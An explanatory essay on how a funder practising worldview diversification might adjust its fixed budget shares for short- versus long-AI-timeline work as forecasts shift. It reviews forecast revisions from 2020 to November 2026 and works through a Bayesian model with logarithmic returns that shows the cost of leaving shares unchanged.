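# Updating fixed worldview budget shares as AI timeline forecasts change

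## What are fixed worldview shares, and what could change them?

Worldview diversification is a way of dividing a charitable budget among rival views of what does the most good. A funder that practises it puts large sums behind each of several worldviews and judges the grants made under each by that worldview's own standards, rather than ranking every possible grant on one scale. The best-known practitioner is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

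Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, set out the idea in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). He used "worldview" for a set of contestable beliefs that makes one kind of giving look better than others. One worldview favours malaria nets, another helping caged hens, and another preventing global catastrophes. Each combines moral beliefs, such as how much chickens count, with factual beliefs and views about method, such as how far to trust a speculative calculation. A fixed share, or bucket, is a percentage of the budget that a funder reserves for one worldview and spends by that worldview's standards.

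Any such percentage rests partly on beliefs about how soon artificial intelligence will transform society, and forecasts of that date have changed a good deal since 2022. Whether the percentages should change too depends partly on why a funder would want them.

### One scale or several

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018) contrasts two ways of choosing grants. Under the "default approach", the funder estimates how every cause would perform on a common metric, such as lives improved per dollar, and makes a grant only if it beats the last dollar the funder would otherwise spend anywhere. Under the "diversifying approach", the funder first divides its capital into buckets, and a grant has to beat only the last dollar in its own bucket, so a hen-welfare grant in one bucket never competes directly with a malaria programme in another.

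Karnofsky laid out a serious argument for the default approach before arguing against it. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell credited with saving a year of life for about $100, with campaigns against battery cages, which he put at about one cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life. The campaigns do some 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two kinds of year are valued equally, and none if hens do not suffer in a way that matters. The two causes do about equal good only within a narrow range of moral weights, so one worldview is probably far better than the rest. If the gap really is 10,000-fold, even a 1% chance that the higher-value worldview is right is enough to justify betting everything on it. A philanthropist also lacks an investor's reason to hedge, since achieving nothing does not bankrupt anyone.

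Karnofsky's 2018 update raised four objections to this, starting with the choice of metric. A funder might give 50% probability to each of two views, one on which a chicken counts for 1% of a human and one on which it counts for nothing. Measured in human units, a chicken then has an expected weight of 0.5%, so helping 300,000 chickens beats helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken units, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is also astronomical, so helping people always comes out ahead. The same beliefs therefore lead to opposite budgets depending on the unit, and there is no clear principle for choosing the unit.

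The calculation also relies on a method that is itself in dispute. Some people favour conventional charity because they distrust explicit estimates built on guesswork, and a funder that uses such an estimate to weigh their distrust has already ruled against them. Spending everything on one cause has practical drawbacks too. The funder has staff, lessons and credibility only in that cause, and if the cause is the long-term future, it may never observe whether its grants worked.

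The last objection appeals to intuition. In Open Philanthropy's example, hen campaigns do the equivalent of 5 human life-years of good per dollar and ordinary global health giving does 0.002. Then someone finds a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million human life-years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is about a thousand times better than the usual ways of helping people, but a funder using a single metric would reject it because hen campaigns do more good per dollar. Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it.

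Dividing a budget into buckets can make sense even to someone who accepts a common unit for comparing worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, past a certain point, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. For example, a donor might have ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one unit achieves X in an ordinary worldview, spending all ten on the best worldview achieves 2 × 5X = 10X, while spending one on each achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. It also gives small donors little reason to diversify, and he did not recommend diversifying to someone giving $100,000 a year.

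The 2018 update said that allocations should take into account credence in each worldview, how much is at stake if it is true, practical needs, and the deals that the worldviews might make with one another if they were separate people. These considerations don't yield specific percentages. The update's working figures were at least 50% of capital for work on the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Half of that 10% was strictly fixed at 5% of total giving each year. The other half was a pot that GiveWell could draw down at whatever pace would do the most good.

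Worldview shares are fixed in the sense that a new estimate of some grant's value does not change them from one month to the next. But Open Philanthropy expected to revisit its allocations periodically and to smooth large budget changes over several years. The worldviews have changed too. In 2018 they were long-termist, near-termist human-centric and near-termist animal-inclusive. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the funder's current explainer, lists global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The funder now divides money broadly by how credible it finds each worldview, and says it does not use a precise formula.

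### Where AI timelines come in

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given milestone. Funders care most about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, although forecasters define it in different ways. People often reduce a timeline to its median, which leaves out how uncertain the forecast is. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives more than a 10% chance that it comes after 2050.

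A funder has to plan for all of those dates. Short-timeline work is useful mainly if transformative AI comes soon, while long-timeline work, such as founding a research field or much of the work on other existential risks, is useful mainly if it comes late or never. Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he thinks needs about five years from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so he would give a book about an 80% chance of being in time. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 70% would give the book a 30% chance. The two could agree about everything else and still want to split a budget very differently.

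A budget split into a "short timelines" bucket and a "long timelines" bucket is mostly a model, useful because it isolates the effect of the forecast. Open Philanthropy, the funder that made buckets well known, has not worked that way. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder, whether it divided capital within its main cause areas, for example between short and long timelines. Cotra answered that it had no firmly articulated worldview divisions beyond the three main ones, though softer considerations, such as the strength of feedback loops, could affect how much an opportunity received. A colleague on its cause-prioritisation team wrote on the same forum that the organisation had no house view on AI timelines.

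So timeline beliefs usually affect spending within the broader buckets or the split between them. Muehlhauser (2026), who heads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as the team's timelines shortened, it put more effort into finding founders for projects that did not yet exist, and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this. That changed which AI grants the team made, but not how much global health or animal welfare received. A funder could instead enlarge the whole catastrophic-risk bucket at the expense of the others.

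Practice has moved slightly closer to the model since Cotra's answer. *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised a job on a new team for projects that would be particularly valuable under short timelines. By 2026 the team was called Short Timelines Special Projects. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* describes its broad remit as making sure that if money can improve outcomes in a short-timeline world, it does. The same notice puts the catastrophic-risk division's expected grants for 2026 at around $1 billion and mentions no percentage reserved for the team.

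There is also a principled reason to hesitate over timeline buckets. The date of transformative AI is a question of fact, so two people who disagree about it can share every value and count success in the same unit. The problem of comparing chicken units with human units does not arise. Karnofsky similarly wrote in a footnote to the 2018 update that he thought the default approach would be the appropriate way to handle uncertainty about whether animals are conscious, treated purely as a factual question. The remaining arguments for a timeline bucket are diminishing returns, the practical value of having staff ready for either case, and distrust of speculative forecasts. That distrust carries some weight here because people who disagree about timelines often also disagree about method, including how reliable past AI trends are as a guide.

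### What can move a share

Suppose a funder using the model puts 20% of its budget into short-timeline work and 80% into long-timeline work. Rebalancing means changing those shares rather than which grants the funder makes within them. The funder might rebalance because its credence in short timelines has changed, its giving opportunities have changed, or there is less time left to act.

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a credence, and it is simplest when written in odds:

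new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose a funder has a 20% credence in short timelines, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then does something the funder thought 80% likely if timelines were short and 20% likely if they were long. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 4 and the credence rises to 50%. Equivalently, of 100 possible worlds, 20 have short timelines and 80 have long ones. The event happens in 16 of each, so half of the worlds where it happens have short timelines.

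An event that both hypotheses predicted equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a funder's credences, however impressive it is. The size of an update also depends on the starting credence. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a credence of 50% to 80%, but raises a credence of 2% to only about 7.5%, so two funders can interpret the same news correctly and still have very different credences.

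A funder that sets shares in proportion to credence, one of the methods in the 2018 update, would now raise its short-timeline share from 20% to 50%, but proportionality is only a rule of thumb. A rough research note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, separates the likelihood of a timeline from its "leverage", or how much good resources can do if that timeline turns out to be the real one. Forethought's essay recommends hedging by weighting short timelines somewhat more heavily than their probability warrants, because the world is least prepared for them, but warns that people already working on AI risk may be overdoing it. Coefficient Giving's June 2026 job listing, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, similarly defends the short-timelines team by arguing that the downside of preparing is probably much smaller than the downside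 of being caught unprepared, and that much of the work is useful on any timeline.

Giving opportunities can change even when credences do not. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would commit a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. The founders had long wanted to spend faster, and Reid gives two reasons for doing so now. The funder expects many more donors in the coming years, so it expects a dollar to save more lives now than later, and charities need time to grow before they can absorb larger sums. Neither reason involves a new view about how much global health matters compared with other causes.

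The same forces affect AI grants, where they can push in opposite directions. An urgent, unfilled gap is a reason to enlarge the short-timeline share, but an influx of new donors is a reason to shrink it because the next dollar does less. Muehlhauser reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that there are too few grantmakers to place the money, so some of it waits another year. A funder short of grantmakers may accomplish very little by raising the percentage until it hires more people.

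The right share can change as time passes, even if the forecast stays the same. A funder that is almost certain transformative AI will arrive in 2035 can sensibly pay in 2026 for a book that needs five years to have an effect, but not in 2031. Doctoral training and new research fields also become too slow to fund, each at its own date. Money meant for slow projects must then go to faster ones, or to projects that would be useful in the unlikely case that the forecast is wrong. The approaching date also affects how fast to spend, because according to Ord, plans that mature after transformative AI arrives are likely to be seriously disrupted.

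The June 2026 listing from Coefficient Giving mentions timelines that seem shorter than before, perhaps only a few years left to make a difference, and much more philanthropic capital for the transition to transformative AI. One event can cause all three, and they may call for different changes to the budget. Suppose new evidence in 2026 moves a funder's median forecast from 2035 to 2029. This raises its credence in short timelines, which favours short-timeline work. But other donors have seen the same evidence and are funding the same projects, and any project that needs four years will now probably finish too late. If those effects are strong enough, the funder should cut its short-timeline share even though it has become more confident that timelines are short.

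## How far have AI timeline forecasts moved since 2020?

In 2020 the best-known forecast of transformative AI had a median of about 2050. In November 2026 another group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. The gap exaggerates the change, because the two forecasts came from different people and concerned different milestones. A funder deciding whether to change its budget shares needs to know how far the same people have moved on the same question, and why. Forecasts move because of new evidence, because forecasters revise their models, and sometimes because they change what they are forecasting.

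### From 2050 to 2040

For the 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, then projected when a developer could afford that much. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she said her milestone, transformative AI, would make economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

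By August 2022, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2040, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). She gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, up from 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050, up from 50%.

Cotra expressed the change in the 2036 figures as a likelihood ratio. The odds rose from 15 to 85 to 35 to 65, and dividing the new odds by the old gives about 3. The same calculation for 2050 gives only 1.5. A ten-year move in a median can come from a fairly modest update, and the size of the update depends on which date the funder cares about.

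The reason Ajeya Cotra ranked first for shortening her timeline was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI, and most of the change did not come from news. She had assumed that a transformative system would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because AI that speeds up AI research would soon produce the rest. If the field needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made it ten times faster would cut that to one year. She expected the same eventual impact, but from a narrower initial capability that would probably arrive sooner.

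She also changed the model in several ways. A system that only had to automate AI research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which lowered her estimate of the compute needed to train it. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Instead of just extending past trends, she allowed for profitable AI products attracting more research money and for early AI systems doing some of the research.

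Events since 2020 counted for less in Cotra's update. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, kept improving as developers made models bigger, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. AI systems beat forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, though she wasn't sure how much weight that deserved. She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. Some evidence suggested longer timelines. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into popular products, and new research on efficient training implied that a model of a given size would need more data. She judged this evidence a lot weaker than the evidence for shorter timelines.

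Cotra's figures were also noisy. She wrote that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day or if the question had been framed differently. She thought she had an incentive to move too slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, but also felt pressure to move too quickly because her social circle mostly expected AI soon. A shift of a year or two in one person's median may therefore mean very little.

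### Same question, different answers

The wording of a forecasting question can matter more than any of these changes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, reviews earlier predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. In a 2023 survey, academic AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for one definition of very capable AI and 2116 for another. This 69-year gap is almost seven times the change in Cotra's median. Their answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would have a given probability.

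Forecasting sites gave much earlier dates than the survey. By December 2025, a combined figure from Metaculus, where users post probabilities on future events, and the prediction market Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. The difference between that figure and the survey's is weak evidence of how far opinion moved after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because the people and the definitions both differ.

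Forecasters disagree even when they use the same careful definition. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from when Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, he, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch each estimated when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, though each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Switching from one of these advisers to another would have changed a funder's forecast by more than any of the later revisions did.

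The clearest case of evidence moving a forecast is a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He kept Cotra's way of estimating how much computation AGI would need and added the effect of AI automating its own development. With Davidson's settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with the newer figures gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast moved about a decade earlier, although the definition of AGI and the model's structure did not change.

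### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Few forecasters have explained their revisions as fully as the AI Futures Project. Its best-known publication, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took that year for the group's median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Because timeline forecasts have a long tail of later dates, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which half of the probability has accumulated.

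Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, according to co-author Scott Alexander's post *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median for AGI of 2032 in December 2024. He moved it to 2031 in April 2025, after results from the group's timelines model, and to 2033 that July, after corrections to the model.

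In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The old model, with median settings, had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. Overall, the group's estimate for full automation of coding moved 3 to 5 years later. The main cause was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and the group wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had. A funder that had relied on the old model had good reason to follow the correction, but other funders had learned much less from it.

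Lifland and Kokotajlo still combined the model's output with their own judgment. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, largely to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding automation would come sooner than the model implied, but he mostly deferred to it.

Their later updates concern two milestones. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to reach, because the company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

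| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | New evidence, revised benchmark and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

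The April change moved both men's medians about a year and a half earlier in roughly three months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed it mostly to results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

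Part of this change came from METR's revision of its benchmark. METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the revised version showed faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, though its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his move came from a new judgement about the threshold, although his actual model is more complicated.

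Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published two weeks later, independently supported the rest. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were trying to depend less on METR's benchmark. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added one method that uses AI companies' revenue and another that uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

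The result is sensitive to the starting uplift, which is not well known. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, had reported about 4 on average. Starting at 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting at 4 moves it to about September 2027. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him similar dates. The authors acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of inputs.

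They described their timelines as slightly shorter but not much changed. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also changed the question by making every forecast conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and some had assumed the second. A funder that thinks governments might intervene should expect later dates than these, even if it agrees with the forecasters about the technology.

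### November 2026

On 5 November, after 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR published the report that contributed most to the group's next revision. Its staff studied internal performance data, computing use, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

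The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

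Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. This fits the central estimates, because 80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The same conversion turns the lower estimate of 1.4 into about 1.3, which would have been less surprising.

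All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's August median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. His timeline therefore shortened more than Kokotajlo's, by at least two years in under three months. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's median for such AI had been around 2030.

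To see what METR's result implied, the group kept only simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates, because this implied the acceleration was growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

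The new evidence clearly caused this revision, but it is less clear how far the forecast should have moved. The model had given the observed result less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as to select the simulations that match the result. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors very unlikely to undermine the main result.

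Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the update but not with all of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many were catching up, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and people should have made much of this update earlier. If he is right, part of the November jump was a delayed response to old evidence, and its size overstates what METR discovered.

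### A panel with much later dates

Other forecasters still expected to wait decades. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that a demanding version of AGI existed. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

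In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' chance by 2039 is roughly 20% (80% × 25%), and their median falls between 2050 and 2065.

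Differences in definition explain some of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, but probably not most of it. The AI Futures Project gave at least a 35% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The panel gave its own milestone, which is in most respects easier to reach, about a 20% chance by 2039. However, the panel included a cost limit and a requirement for agreement, and it did not assume that development would go as fast as possible. Its members also answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

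The panel's expectations of AI's impact rose slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In both surveys, members rated the likely importance of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This comparison is cleaner than most because the question and the respondents stayed the same, but it measures expected impact rather than an arrival date.

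The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon METR had measured at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters had also underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than any other group, by the count in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). This is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but a forecaster who is wrong about software benchmarks this year can still be right that automating every office job will take decades.

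## What would continuous expected-value updating do to the budget?

Under continuous expected-value updating, a funder has no fixed shares. It revises its credences with each piece of evidence and immediately moves money to wherever it expects the next dollar to do the most good. Coefficient Giving does not work this way, but the policy is a useful benchmark for how much a funder loses by leaving its shares alone.

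To apply expected-value updating, a funder needs a credence in each case and an estimate of how much good each kind of work does at each level of spending. The funder compares the good done by the last dollar in each use, weighted by the credence that the work will matter, and moves money from the worse use to the better. As a use receives more money, its best projects become fully funded and the next dollar does less good. The funder stops when the last dollar does equal expected good in both uses.

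Continuous expected-value updating would split the budget only if returns diminish. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder would put everything into whichever use looked better, and a credence that moved from 49% to 51% could move the whole budget from one use to the other. A commenter on the forum post *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* argued that any method for turning credences into shares has to include diminishing returns somewhere, and that its results depend on how it does so.

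### A $100 million budget

Suppose a funder splits $100 million a year between short-timeline and long-timeline AI work. Each kind of work pays off only if its timeline turns out to be right, and a given amount of progress is worth the same in either case. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $40 million to $80 million.

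Write p for the funder's credence in short timelines and s for the share it gives to short-timeline work. The expected good is then

p ln(100s) + (1 − p) ln(100(1 − s))

The last million dollars of short-timeline work adds about p/(100s), and the last million of long-timeline work adds about (1 − p)/(100(1 − s)). These are equal when s = p, so the best short-timeline share, s, equals the credence in short timelines, p. Setting shares in proportion to credence is only a rule of thumb in general, but it is exactly right under these assumptions.

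A funder with 20% credence in short timelines spends $20 million on short-timeline work and $80 million on long-timeline work, and the last million in each adds 0.01 to expected value. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises its credence to 50% by Bayes' rule. The projects haven't changed, but the last million now adds 0.025 in short-timeline work and about 0.006 in long-timeline work, a ratio of 4, the same as the likelihood ratio. The funder moves $30 million to short-timeline work, and at $50 million each the last million again adds 0.01 in both.

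The policy also cuts shares. The evidence in the example was 80% likely if timelines were short and 20% likely if they were long, so the funder should have given it a 32% chance of appearing. If it fails to appear, the credence falls from 20% to about 6%, and short-timeline work should lose $14 million. A funder that raises its short-timeline share after each advance but never cuts it after a period without advances will end up with too large a share, even if it judges every advance correctly.

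### The cost of a stale share

Now suppose the funder keeps its old share s although its credence has moved to p. Its loss is the expected good at the best share minus the expected good at the actual one. The size of the budget cancels out, leaving

loss = p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))

For a share of 20% and a credence of 50%, this is 0.5 ln(2.5) + 0.5 ln(0.625), or 0.223. With logarithmic returns, cutting the whole budget by a fifth causes the same loss, ln(1/0.8). So $100 million split 20 to 80 does only as much expected good as $80 million split evenly.

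| Credence in short timelines | Yearly loss from keeping a 20% share | Equivalent cut to a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 | $3.6 million |
| 20% | 0 | None |
| 25% | 0.007 | $0.7 million |
| 30% | 0.028 | $2.8 million |
| 40% | 0.105 | $9.9 million |
| 50% | 0.223 | $20 million |
| 80% | 0.832 | $56 million |

The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap between the budget share and the credence. With a 20% share, the gap is six times as large at a credence of 50% as at 25%, and the loss is about 30 times as large. Small gaps cause little loss because, near the best split, the last dollar does almost as much good in one use as in the other.

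The loss also depends on the date that separates "short" from "long" timelines. Suppose a funder shared Ajeya Cotra's views and didn't change its shares after her 2022 revision. With a cutoff of 2036 and a 15% share for short timelines, it would have lost the equivalent of about 11% of its budget each year. With a cutoff of 2050 and a 50% share, it would have lost about 2%.

The same formula appears in the theory of gambling. In *Investing is Compression*, Stiffelman (2026) analyzes a race in which a gambler must spread a whole bankroll over the horses and only one wins. To make the money grow fastest over many races, the gambler should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Any other split slows growth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two horses, this is the loss formula above. The argument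 goes back to a 1956 paper by John Kelly of Bell Labs.

A gambler uses logarithms because winnings compound from race to race. Transformative AI arrives only once, so for a funder the formula holds only if the returns to its spending diminish logarithmically.

In Stiffelman's race, the best bets don't depend on the payout odds either. Similarly, if short-timeline grants suddenly bought twice as much research per dollar, the funder's best share for them would stay the same, because the doubling adds a constant to the logarithm and leaves the value of the next dollar unchanged.

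### Other returns and unequal stakes

There are some grounds for assuming logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with the value of solving them. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in difficulty offers roughly as many problems and as much total benefit as the last, but takes ten times the resources. Each doubling of resources then does roughly the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt warned that this pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery is far more valuable than the rest. It may fail for short-timeline work, since much of that work is new.

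A funder can also check the assumption against its own grant applications. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the returns curve from how many dollars a funder could place at each level of cost-effectiveness. Suppose a funder halves its bar, accepting grants that do half as much good per dollar. If that doubles the total it can spend, returns are logarithmic. If it quadruples the total, returns follow the square root of spending, so four times the money does twice the good. According to the post, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but treated GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly than even the square root implies.

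The table shows how the best short-timeline share in the $100 million example changes with these assumptions.

| Assumption | Best share at 20% credence | Best share at 50% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equal stakes | 20% | 50% |
| Returns follow spending to the power 0.3 | 12% | 50% |
| Returns follow the square root of spending | 6% | 50% |
| Returns diminish faster: doubling spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter | 33% | 50% |
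| Logarithmic returns, short case matters twice as much | 33% | 67% |
| Logarithmic returns, long case matters 1.3 to 1.5 times as much | 14% to 16% | 40% to 43% |
| Logarithmic returns, short-timeline work half as useful as long-timeline work in the long case | 40% | 100% |

With square-root returns, the odds of the best share are the square of the credence odds, so credence odds of 1 to 4 become share odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. The same evidence therefore moves $44 million instead of $30 million, and a funder that stayed at 6% would lose the equivalent of 26% of its budget. The exponent of 0.3 in the second row matches Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money would achieve about twice as much, since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2.

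Returns that diminish faster have the opposite effect. If good projects run out quickly because grantmakers or founders are scarce, as may be true of AI safety in 2026, a funder should start with a more even split and change it less when forecasts change. All the curves give the same split at a credence of 50%, because with equal stakes the two uses are then equivalent. They differ in how far the budget should have leaned towards long timelines before the evidence arrived.

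With logarithmic returns, the budget odds of short versus long timelines equal the credence odds multiplied by the ratio of their stakes. If the stakes are twice as high under short timelines, credence odds of 1 to 4 become budget odds of 2 to 4, so short timelines get 33% of the budget.

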